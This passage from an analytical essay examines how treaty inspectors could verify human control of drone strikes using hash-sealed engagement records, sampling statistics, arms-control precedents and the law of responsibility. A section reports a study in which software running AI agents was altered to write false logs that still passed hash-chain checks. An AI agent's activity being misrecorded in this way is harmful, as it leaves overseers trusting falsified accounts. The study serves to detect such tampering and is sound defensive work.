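To see how the seal works, suppose the whole engagement record were one character, 1 if a person gave the command to fire and 0 if nobody did. Computers store the two characters as eight-bit strings that differ only in the last bit.

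| File | Stored as | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00110000 | 5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9 |
| 1 | 00110001 | 6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b |

Changing one bit changed nearly the whole hash. The two hashes match in only 4 of their 64 characters, about as many as chance would produce.

Suppose a weapon fired on its own and the glass box sealed the file "0". The inspectors hold its code, which begins 5fec. A month later an officer changes the file to "1" and hands it over. The inspectors hash it, get a code that begins 6b86, and know that this is not the file the glass box sealed.

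The same function always gives the same code for the same file, so the inspectors can repeat the calculation on their own computer. They cannot work backwards from the code to the file, which is why Gubrud and Altmann could say that a thief who stole the whole database would find only "strings of gibberish". This holds for video, which is far too detailed to guess, but not for the one-character file, because anyone can hash both 0 and 1 and see which code matches. A system that hashed short items separately, such as an operator's identity code, would have to add a long random number to each one first.

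It must also be practically impossible to find two files with the same hash. This matters more here than in many other uses of hashing, because the state creates the record itself. If it could prepare two versions with the same hash, it could seal one and later show the other. Mittelsteadt considers such a match immensely improbable with the best functions, but notes that researchers have found serious weaknesses in some that reputable organisations once supported. A treaty meant to last for decades would need a way to replace its hash function.

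Gubrud and Altmann wanted states to be able to reveal selected details of an attack without handing over the whole record. A Merkle tree makes this possible. The system hashes each part of the record separately, then combines those hashes step by step into one. The state can then show one part, plus a few hashes, and prove that the part belonged to the sealed record. A single hash of the whole file does not allow this, because an inspector can check it only against the complete file. If the state cuts out ten seconds that show a secret sensor, the hash no longer matches. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees.

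### What each item proves

Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They aimed for a hard-to-forge trail of evidence in which each item supports a limited conclusion.

| Item | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity codes | Whose keys were in use | Whether their owners were holding them |
| Recording of the screen | What information the operator had | Whether the operator looked at it or understood it |
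| Video of hands and console | Somebody worked the controls | Whether software had already chosen the target |
| Log of commands | Which commands the console received, and in what order | Whether the weapon needed them in order to fire |
| Matching hash | The record has not changed since the glass box sealed it | Whether the record was true at that moment |
| The weapon's launch record | The weapon fired, and when | What made it fire |
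| Console's identifier on the weapon | The weapon was in contact with that console at about the time of the attack | Whether the weapon acted on the console's command |
| Correct order of times | The command came early enough to have caused the shot | Whether it did cause it |

The items are stronger evidence together than separately. If the screen shows a truck, a hand presses the button, the log contains the command, and the drone's own data shows a launch at the same truck a second later, the simplest explanation is that a person ordered the attack.

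Even a complete and truthful record does not show that the person judged well. If an officer approves a name from a list after 20 seconds, as sources in the Lavender investigation described, the glass box will still produce a valid identifier. Zhao argues that in software, too, neither a logged confirmation nor a formal approval shows what the person who gave it understood.

The record would still help an investigator assess the decision, because it would show what was on the screen. If the screen showed only a name and a score, it gave the operator no independent evidence. If the operator watched the farm for an hour before selecting the truck, a record that started just before the selection would make a careful decision look hasty. Gubrud and Altmann did not specify how long the recording should be, and an army that wanted to defend its officers would have a reason to save more.

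The record has a larger gap when the commander and the operator are different people. The 2013 standards require the commander to have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, but the camera films the operator's console. If the commander approves the strike by telephone from another building, the record will contain the commander's identity code but nothing about what the commander saw. The scheme would need a second recording whenever the two roles are split.

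### When the sealed record is false

A glass box seals whatever data it receives, so if the console sends it a false record, that record's hash will still match at every later check.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The software that runs an agent usually also writes the log of what the agent did. Dai, Yang and colleagues altered one such piece of software so that it wrote false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the AI had never produced. The software sealed each log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, and all 28 chains passed the check.

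Careful reading did not help much either. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and had 20 people read these and unaltered logs, three to each log. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. An inspector who watches an altered recording of a strike may do no better, though a video offers different clues from a text log.

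A second log did help. It was kept by a separate program that recorded the messages between the AI and the software running it. In one set of runs, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The false logs came from software agents, and drones may fail in other ways, but a hash protects a file the same way whatever the file contains.

Gubrud and Altmann said that the glass box on the drone could detect a weapon launch independently, by a signal from the weapon, or by both methods. Only independent detection provides a real second source. If the drone's software doesn't report a launch, a box that relies on the software will miss it, but a sensor that detects the jolt will still register it.

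An independent count can also reveal missing records. In Zhao's worked example, a company's AI agent has a signed log of three emails with attachments, but the mail server shows that four went out from the agent's account. The log may therefore be incomplete even though its signature is valid. Similarly, if a drone's glass box has registered four launches but the console has produced only three identifiers, somebody has to explain the fourth launch. Zhao would not immediately call this a violation, since the missing entry might be a recording fault.

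Zhao proves, for a simple model of such logs, that a claim about every action is easier to refute than to support. If the log of commands is complete, a single launch without a human command refutes a state's claim that people ordered all its attacks. To support that claim, the state would need records that would have captured any launch without a command. A sealed record can therefore help to clear one strike, but sealed records can clear a whole campaign only if inspectors know that no attack is missing from them.

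Under the 2024 variant, this count is weaker, because the only recorder left is the one at the control station.

### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

Altmann argues that most of the scheme already exists, because armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks and would only have to add the hashing software, the glass boxes and a way for inspectors to read them. He calls the extra cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is plausible for a large drone with a proper control station. A soldier who flies a small drone from a trench probably has no camera pointed at his hands, and fitting one to every controller would be a bigger change.

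Aviation has the longest experience with such recorders. Larger aircraft began carrying them in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Early flight recorders stored navigation data and the pilots' control inputs. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings, so recording how people and machines share control is a familiar task. However, an airline normally wants to prevent crashes, whereas a state that has broken a treaty has a strong reason to tamper with the evidence.

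A closer parallel is the data store that UN Regulation No. 157 requires in cars with automated lane keeping, which steer and control their own speed on motorways. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. The original text, which the legal research service Lexploria reproduces, lists the events that the car must log. They include:

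- the driver switching the system on or off;
- the driver overriding it by steering, braking or accelerating;
- the system asking the driver to take over, and why;
- emergency manoeuvres, collisions and serious failures.

Each entry has a date and a time, accurate to within one second. The officials who drafted the rule considered treating 2,500 entries as equivalent to six months of use, or about 14 entries a day.

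The main purpose of this log is close to Gubrud and Altmann's. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) reports that its experts wanted the data mainly to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was in control, with liability a possible secondary use. The log records much less than an engagement record does, because the original rule required only enough data to show who was driving and when. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* also recommends saving sensor data and the car's movements around a collision.

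Under the version of the car rules in force since January 2023, the system can switch on only if the data store is working. If the store fails during a journey, the car must immediately ask the driver to take over. A treaty could similarly require that a weapon not fire while its glass box is broken. In the 2013 scheme, Gubrud and Altmann asked only that inspectors check the boxes periodically. Soldiers would object that a broken recorder could leave them defenceless. One compromise would be to allow firing without a working recorder only in self-defence, and to require a report afterwards.

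Timestamps accurate to one second would be far too coarse for weapons. It usually matters little whether a car's driver took over at 12:59:58 or 12:59:59, but in the example over the farm, a one-second difference determines whether the command came before the shot.

Winfield and Marina Jirotka first argued in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box". The 2022 paper is a draft standard for the box in robots that interact with people, such as companions and guides. The box stores sensor readings, movements and decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot interfere with the robot. Every box must contain the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, a requirement similar to Gubrud and Altmann's.

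Some details of the draft suit accident investigation better than arms control. Recording the reason for the robot's decision is optional. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest records, so a state could get rid of the record of an attack by waiting. Each record is protected by a non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental damage but which a forger could reproduce. The draft sensibly stores the robot's own time beside the recorder's, in case the two differ.

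A glass box would rarely need to overwrite anything, because it stores only identifiers. Each identifier is a 32-byte SHA-256 hash stored with an 8-byte timestamp, so a million of them would need about 40 megabytes. The engagement records that the state keeps are much larger. One minute of two video streams, at a moderate 5 megabits a second each, takes up about 75 megabytes.

### Ukraine's strike videos

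Ukraine shows that an army can collect video evidence of drone strikes on a very large scale. Its units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on new equipment. *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, explains that each claimed hit needs at least two supporting videos. In the case it describes, the attack drone filmed a Russian soldier until the picture cut out, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body.

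Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that 95% of the country's drone units have joined the programme. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that a casualty is worth 12 points and a destroyed tank 40, and that the total for one month was 914,101 points. Units submit their hits through Delta, the battlefield system. The verified videos there form a data set that, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026), is also used to train AI.

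Ukrainian officials said that drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in April 2026. If each casualty had been a separate claim with two videos, the programme would have received about 70,400 videos that month, or 2,350 a day. The real number may be quite different, since one strike can hit several people and units also claim for vehicles and equipment. If each casualty had a 75-megabyte engagement record, the month's records would take up about 2.6 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, so storage is no obstacle.

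The many videos are limited evidence of human control. They show the target and what happened to it, but they need not show who was flying the drone, what that person commanded or whether software picked the target. An autonomous drone could earn the same points with the same footage. The Post could not independently verify the videos it saw, and the government that checks the claims is also a party to the war. No outside body holds a hash of the footage that would reveal later changes.

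They are also a poor guide to the attacks that investigators would most want to examine. A unit has a reason to submit a successful strike on a soldier, but gains nothing from submitting one that missed or that killed a farmer. A treaty record would have to include every attack, whatever its result, and should not depend on what the crew chooses to send in. Rewards may also affect how crews fight.

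The soldier in the Post's account threw his hands above his head and began to run just before the video feed ended. An engagement record could show when the operator chose him as a target and what was on the screen at that moment. It might also show whether there was still time to turn the drone away. The people who watch the recording would have to judge whether the gesture meant surrender or panic, and whether the operator could have told the difference.

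### Work still to be done

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working prototype of the recorder for weapons. In 2024 Altmann still described development and testing as future work. He thought engineers could start by simulating the glass boxes, the hashing and the link to the treaty organisation, without help from any army. Tests on real hardware would need states to cooperate, and he suggested following the example of the United Kingdom and Norway, which worked together on ways to verify nuclear disarmament.

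The most relevant recent engineering is civilian. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* describes software that stores a durable receipt for each decision about what an AI system may do, and measures the overhead this adds. Its components, such as signed logs and Merkle trees, are not new. But Dai and colleagues examined 16 widely used programs for running AI agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program itself. Civilian engineers know how to build such records but seldom do, even though their systems don't have to withstand jamming or explosions.

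## How inspectors would check compliance

A sealed record is useful only if somebody outside the army later asks to see it. Gubrud and Altmann assigned this task to a treaty implementing organisation, an international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They described its work in a few paragraphs, and Altmann added some detail in 2024, but much of the procedure is still unspecified.

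### From the register to an inquiry

Before any attack, each state registers its remotely operated weapons with the organisation. Altmann would borrow from European arms control, in which states exchange photographs of each type of weapon and, for tanks, the gun's calibre and the unladen weight. He would add the size of uncrewed weapons. Inspectors then visit bases to compare the weapons with the register and check that the glass boxes work and are properly installed.

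Inspecting each drone suits large models better than the cheap ones that Russia and Ukraine have fielded by the million, many of which fly only once. By comparison, the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Inspectors under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years. For small drones, inspectors would probably have to check the control stations, which outlast the drones, and examine samples at the factory.

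If the strike on the truck at the farm in the earlier example happened on 10 March, inspectors could download the strike's identifier on their next visit to the base. Altmann also suggests a faster method, in which the control station sends the identifier to a national server and the organisation fetches it from there over a secure link. Speed matters because only the glass box protects the identifier until the organisation has its own copy. After that, the state cannot change or withdraw it.

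In November the organisation asks for the record itself. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the record is no longer useful to an enemy. The state sends the record, and the inspectors compute its hash and compare it with the hash they have held since March.

If the two hashes differ, the file has changed since the glass box sealed it, perhaps because someone tampered with it or a disk failed. The state may also have no file to send because a shell destroyed the control station. Neither result proves that a machine chose the truck. But the treaty would require states to keep and produce these records, so an unexplained gap would be a breach even if a person chose the truck. Gubrud and Altmann did not say how many lost records a state at war could excuse, so negotiators would have to set a limit.

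If the hashes match, the inspectors read the contents. They check that the command came before the shot, that somebody's hands were on the controls, and that the truck was on the screen when the operator selected it. It is much harder to judge whether the commander had enough information apart from the software's output. That takes people who know the weapon well, and Gubrud and Altmann wanted the organisation to build that expertise.

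On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, killing 168 people by the Iranian authorities' count. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that found a likely cause in the Maven targeting system, where out-of-date data still classified the school as a military compound. A sealed record of such a strike might well show that people gave all the necessary commands. It would also show what was on their screens, so an inspector could check whether they had any evidence newer than the label. The strike would comply with a norm that requires only a human command, but not with one that applies the 2013 standards if the label was all the commander had.

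When doubts remain, the organisation can open an inquiry. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state hand over the record in encrypted form and reveal only the relevant details. The inquiry would examine whether the weapon was operating autonomously or under accountable human control, a narrower question than whether the attack was lawful. The organisation would investigate "when so mandated", so the treaty would have to specify who can give that mandate. If most members had to agree, a state with enough allies could block an inquiry.

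### Random requests and challenges

In the 2013 proposal, the organisation could ask for a record only when it had enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. In 2024 Altmann suggested that it could also ask for records of attacks picked at random.

Random requests matter because states are reluctant to accuse one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. With random requests, no state has to make an accusation. The organisation would have to select attacks at random after it had received the identifiers, so that no state could know in advance which attacks the inspectors would examine.

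How many records they need follows from a standard formula:

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a share f of a state's attacks broke the rule and inspectors draw n records at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose 5% of the attacks were violations. One record then has a 95% chance of being clean, and two have a 0.95 × 0.95 chance, or about 90%, of both being clean. For 59 records, the chance that all are clean falls to 4.8%, so the inspectors have a 95.2% chance of finding at least one violation.

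| Share of attacks in violation | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the number of attacks, provided it is large. If each of the 35,200 Russian casualties that Ukraine attributed to drones in April 2026 had been a separate attack, 299 records would be less than 1% of the month's total. At an hour per record, one inspector could read all 299 in about 37 working days. When there are few attacks, inspectors need to read fewer records but a larger share of the total. If 2 of 40 attacks were violations, they would have to read 31 of the 40 records.

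Inspectors can't rule out violations just because a random sample contains none. If 59 records contain no violation, the true rate is unlikely to be 5% or more. But if the true rate is 1%, a sample that size will contain no violations 55% of the time. If only one of the 35,200 attacks broke the rule, a sample of 299 records has less than a 1% chance of including it. Random requests for records can therefore reveal a common practice, but to find a single forbidden strike, inspectors need someone to direct them to it.

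Inspectors can get by with fewer records if they spread their requests across units. Suppose an army has 100 equally busy drone units, and one of them lets its drones choose every target, so 1% of the records show violations. A random draw would need 299 records for a 95% chance of including a violation. Taking one record from each unit is certain to include one, and requires only 100 records.

These figures assume that the list from which the inspectors draw includes every engagement, because they cannot sample an attack that is missing from it. They also assume that the inspectors can recognise a violation from its record. If they recognise only half of the violations they see, a 5% rate is as hard to find as a 2.5% rate would be if they recognised every one, and they need 119 records instead of 59. Reading more records will not help if a record was already false when the glass box sealed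 it and nothing else contradicts it.

Inspectors will also raise false alarms. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, readers who looked for tampering in the logs of AI agents flagged 10% of the unaltered logs. At that rate, inspectors would wrongly flag about six of 59 unaltered records, so the organisation should question the state before announcing a violation.

### Signs visible from outside

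A challenge needs some ground for suspicion, and Altmann suggests two. Weapons might react faster than a person could, or a swarm might split into more independently acting groups than any realistic number of operators could control.

A fast reaction can suggest that no human made the decision, because a remote operator needs time to receive the picture, think and send a command. Kallenborn proposes that sensors could detect the difference in reaction time. If a lorry drives out of a tunnel and a drone turns towards it a tenth of a second later, nobody looked at the lorry first. The number of strikes can also be evidence. If drones hit 120 separate moving vehicles in one minute, and each decision took a minute, then 120 people must have been deciding at once. An army that did have 120 operators could prove it with their recordings.

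Both signs can mislead. Kallenborn points out that hundreds of drones may look coordinated when they are only following preprogrammed satellite-navigation routes, so he would check whether they adapt to events. A sudden turn may be the last stage of an attack on a vehicle that the operator picked earlier. A defensive gun that the treaty permits is supposed to react faster than people can.

Wreckage offers firmer evidence. Kallenborn considers it a strong sign that a recovered drone operated autonomously if it had no means of receiving commands. Finding a chip designed for AI proves little, because a drone may use one to steer towards a target that a person chose. He considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that the drone had no autonomous capability. That seems right for drones that recognise vehicles by camera, but wrong for munitions like the Harpy, which can home in on radar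 signals without modern AI.

Governments may also intercept orders or conversations about autonomous attacks, and they can study an army's doctrine and training. Altmann also suggests using witnesses and material from the internet. Much of this evidence will come from the enemy, who is closest to the weapons and has the most to gain from an accusation. Outside evidence is therefore a reason to ask for the record, but it is seldom enough to convict anyone without it.

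### What could stay undetected

Altmann acknowledges that researchers have not yet systematically studied how states might cheat and what inspectors could do about it. But the main kinds of non-compliance are clear in general terms, and each has a proposed safeguard.

| Non-compliance | Safeguard | What could stay undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared weapons | Registration, visits to bases, observers at exercises, study of wreckage | Weapons that no inspector sees and nobody recovers |
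| Missing records | Comparing launches that the weapons log with commands that the consoles seal | Attacks that neither recorder logged |
| Records that were false when sealed | Two separate recorders, plus witnesses, wreckage and other people's video | A false record that fits all the other evidence |
| Approval without judgement | A recording of the screen and of the time taken | Whether the operator thought about what was on the screen |

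Inspectors can most easily check that a person gave a command, but someone who approves every attack without examining it also meets that condition. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues that clear prohibitions make monitoring and enforcement easier. "Nobody may fire without a command" is clear, but "the commander must have sufficient information" leaves room for argument in almost every case.

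Reading many records together would help inspectors detect approvals that involve no judgement. One decision made in 20 seconds may be sound, but a thousand of them would suggest that the office was approving proposals routinely. Inspectors would also want to know how often officers reject the software's proposals. The current scheme creates a record only when there is an attack, so states would have to record rejections as well.

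None of the safeguards in the table would reveal a capability that an army has never used. A state could comply for ten years while its drones had an autonomous mode for use in a major war. Records of past attacks would therefore do little to reassure a general who is worried about the first day of the next war. Gubrud and Altmann relied mainly on the ban on testing to deter such preparations.

### What earlier treaties can offer

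The closest model for the inspecting organisation is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose own inspectors check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Altmann prefers this to having states inspect each other, as in European arms control, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would have members all over the world. But the convention also offers a warning. Every member has the right to request a challenge inspection, yet none has dared to use it, and an unused right will not do much to deter violations.

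The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, now defunct, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, which inspectors could count. Negotiators cannot copy this method directly, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer 2021) argues that states need a rule about the relation between people and machines, and that counting and capping a category of weapons would miss the point. The glass boxes would, however, let inspectors count launches and commands instead of weapons.

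The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 nuclear missiles looked identical from the outside, but the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example to argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves, and that AI systems have no equivalent.

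That is a serious objection to inspecting the software, but it applies only partly to the records. A sensor on the drone can detect a launch, but inspectors have to infer the decision behind it from video, logs and times.

Joint research on inspecting nuclear warheads is a better precedent for the present stage. In projects such as the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, states have studied verification methods together before any treaty required them. The owner of a warhead may want to prove something about it without revealing its design, and an army with a secret drone faces much the same difficulty. Altmann names these projects as models for testing the glass boxes on real hardware.

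The landmine ban relies more on monitoring by civil society. States report on their stocks and can ask for inquiries, but a civil-society project, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, became what Gubrud and Altmann call the treaty's "de facto independent and respected verification mechanism". They wanted a similar body for autonomous weapons. Its task would be harder, because a mine in the ground is itself evidence that mines were used, but a crater doesn't show whether a person or a machine chose the target.

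Such a body could still help check whether the list of attacks is complete. If local researchers reported that a drone hit a market at a certain time, the organisation could ask the state for that strike's identifier. If there was none, the inspectors would have found an omission that sampling the list could not have revealed.

Some bans have no checks. Gubrud and Altmann mention those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect. These examples are only mildly encouraging, since neither weapon was likely to decide a war, while a swarm of autonomous drones might. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes it as "notoriously violated".

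Treaties with strong checks have also become rare. Wan and colleagues classified 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, so some classifications may be rough, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a fall from 17 to none. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. On this evidence, a treaty with inspectors, registers and sealed records would be an exception to the trend of the past 25 years.

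### The dispute over verifiability

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its final report of March 2021, partly because it believed nobody could verify one. According to the report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, states have no feasible technical way to show one another whether a particular weapon is autonomous. Foreign inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would refuse because this would endanger the security of their weapons.

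Altmann agrees with nearly all of this. He replies that if a treaty requires a human decision for each attack, inspectors don't need to search the software, because they can check afterwards whether a person made the decision.

The disagreement is mainly about what a treaty should forbid. If a treaty bans the capability to attack autonomously, the commission's objection is right, and sealed records do not overcome it. The commission's argument about code does not apply to rules on what armies do. The treaty that Gubrud and Altmann drafted contains both kinds of rule, so the objection still applies to its ban on capability.

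Altmann claims that inspectors could check compliance "with an adequate degree of certainty", but he does not say what degree would be adequate. The sampling formula could give the degree of certainty for random requests, but only for attacks on the list. There is no prototype or systematic study of cheating, so verifying human control seems possible in principle but not yet in practice. The commission wrote that such arms control was "currently technically unverifiable", and that was still true in December 2026.

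The commission left open the possibility of agreements that could one day be verified, and it recommended that the Pentagon and the Department of Energy develop ways to give other countries confidence in a weapon without revealing sensitive details. It also expected AI-enabled weapons to allow "detailed auditing" of what operators and their superiors decide, which is similar to an engagement record, but it did not propose sharing the results with other countries.

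NSCAI did not always insist on verification either. In the same chapter, it urges the United States, Russia and China to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It admits that nobody could verify these declarations, but argues that they could still make a crisis less dangerous. It is unclear why an unverifiable promise would be worth having for nuclear weapons but not for drones. One possible reason is that states have less to gain from breaking the nuclear promise, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war.

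The commission also objected that states had not agreed on a definition, and it expected any commitments from Russia and China to be empty. Better technology would not remove these objections. Inspections are meant to expose empty commitments, but they can do so only in countries that admit inspectors.

Altmann suspects that governments sometimes use doubts about verification as a pretext. He recalls that verifiability was a major issue when the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The National Academies then studied the technical questions for the government and reported in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. This suggests that a convincing answer from engineers may not change a government's mind, though it does not show that the doubts were insincere.

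### Research since 2025

Research on verifying agreements about AI has grown, but much of it is not about weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how to find the computers used for AI, check that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that model evaluation results are authentic. These methods suit data centres, but they would not reveal what a small chip in a drone was doing at a given time.

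Cryptographers can also prove that a particular AI model produced a particular output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a test in which one such proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on a powerful chip. A drone's image-recognition software would be far smaller, so its proofs would presumably be quicker. But such a proof would not show whether a person had looked at the target.

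Weapons buyers could make checks a condition of purchase. *Buyer Beware* (2026), from The Future Society, summarises a policy brief in which George Gor and Kofi Yeboah propose that African states set common conditions for buying weapons with AI or autonomous functions. Suppliers would have to declare those functions, let buyers see their test evidence, and accept checks at delivery and after every update. Regional assessors would let states share the cost, and a buyer could suspend the contract if a supplier's claims proved false. The brief cites a study that found that the African Union and 19 African countries acquired 167 drone systems with autonomous features between 2000 and 2024.

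This avoids part of the commission's objection, because a paying customer can demand access that a rival would never get. It also needs no global treaty. But it checks what the weapon can do, and nobody checks afterwards how the buyer uses it. Buyers could close some of that gap by making a glass box a condition of purchase.

States might also offer evidence voluntarily. In September 2025 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research published *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report by Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig on obligations that states take on without a treaty, such as a moratorium on nuclear tests. Patton and Podvig note that compliance with these obligations is often difficult to confirm because nobody has agreed how to check it. They describe an approach to this problem that they call "demonstrative verification".

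Altmann suggests a similar scheme for drones, in which a government could deposit hashes of its attack recordings with an intermediary that other states trust. If an enemy later accused the government of letting a drone choose its own target, it could publish the recording, and the intermediary could confirm that the file had not changed since the deposit. That might settle one accusation, but if the government chooses which recordings to publish, its other attacks remain unchecked. The government would be more convincing if it deposited a hash for every attack and let the intermediary pick some of the recordings at random.

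Diplomats have moved slightly closer to requiring such records. According to the ICRC (2026), the draft text before the GGE in August 2026 required that the operation of these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A traceability requirement would not give outsiders the right to inspect anything, but it could lead armies to keep such records for their own use. A later treaty would then only have to settle who else may see them.

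## Who is responsible in law when a machine-assisted attack causes harm

An engagement record may prove that a particular officer ordered a strike, but a court may still be unable to punish that officer. International criminal law mostly punishes people who meant to do wrong, and someone who trusted a faulty machine usually did not. Some philosophers go further and argue that a machine might cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible.

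### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from how people assign blame for ordinary devices. The manufacturer specifies what a device will do and, by providing an operating manual, in effect passes control of it to the user. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the candle's owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes neither has control. When a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm and it falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

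Machines that learn while they work make it harder to assign responsibility this way. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that remembers what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross, and uses those memories to choose its own route. If it drives into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars.

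In 2007 Rob Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons. Put together, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators cannot fully predict or control it.
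3. If it then does harm that they could not have foreseen, it is unfair to hold them responsible.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, although in war someone must be responsible for an unjustified killing.

Sparrow concluded, in Schieman's summary, that no autonomous weapon could satisfy the rules of just conduct in war so far as they require that someone can be held responsible for the harm. Matthias did not think society could realistically give up learning machines.

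A weapon's makers may be unable to predict what it will do even if its software stays the same after delivery. Crootof (2016) notes in *War Torts* that a neural network's own designers may not understand why it acted as it did, and that complex systems eventually have accidents even in careful industries.

### Commanders, designers and states

The commander is the obvious person to blame, because they could decide whether to use the weapon even though they could not control what it did. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports an argument that knowingly deploying an unpredictable weapon may itself be reckless. This argument is convincing if the weapon had a bad record, but less so if it passed every test and then failed once, because the commander then had no particular reason not to use it.

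Designers choose the training data and decide when testing is good enough, so they have a good deal of control too. But Boutin expects most unlawful results to come from a combination of design choices, human errors and circumstances. She thinks prosecuting programmers who meant no harm would probably be scapegoating, and prefers to make developers liable for damages under national law.

A state can be legally responsible for the harm even if no guilty individual is identified. That would meet the need for compensation, but it would not satisfy people who think justice requires an individual culprit.

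Other philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap matters so much. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that whether the weapons distribute risk fairly is the crucial moral question, not who is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. People accept some accidents as nobody's fault, as Matthias's sandstorm example shows. But a misdirected weapon is harder to accept than a rover lost at its owners' expense, because it kills people who never agreed to the risk and gained nothing from it.

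Requiring a person to decide on each strike provides someone to hold legally responsible, so the gap argument seems to support the requirement. But a hypothetical case suggests that this helps less than one might expect.

### An ambulance marked as a truck

Suppose two states are at war, and one army uses software that examines drone video and marks military vehicles. The software marks an ambulance on a country road as a military truck. The ambulance has a red cross on each side and is carrying two patients. The operator has two minutes to strike and could zoom in far enough to see the crosses, but trusts the label and approves the strike after six seconds. The commander had authorised strikes on military trucks on that road. The missile kills the driver, a paramedic and both patients.

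A person decided on this strike, so it meets the bare requirement of a human decision. It does not meet Gubrud and Altmann's standards, because the commander and the operator had only the software's label to rely on.

### Proving a war crime

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against medical transport that displays the protective emblems. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the operator:

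- meant to attack the vehicle;
- knew that it was an ambulance displaying the emblem.

The operator meant to attack the vehicle, but thought it was a truck. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if the accused therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, so even a careless one can be a defence. A charge of causing excessive civilian harm would fail too, because the attacker must know that the harm will be clearly excessive, and this operator expected none.

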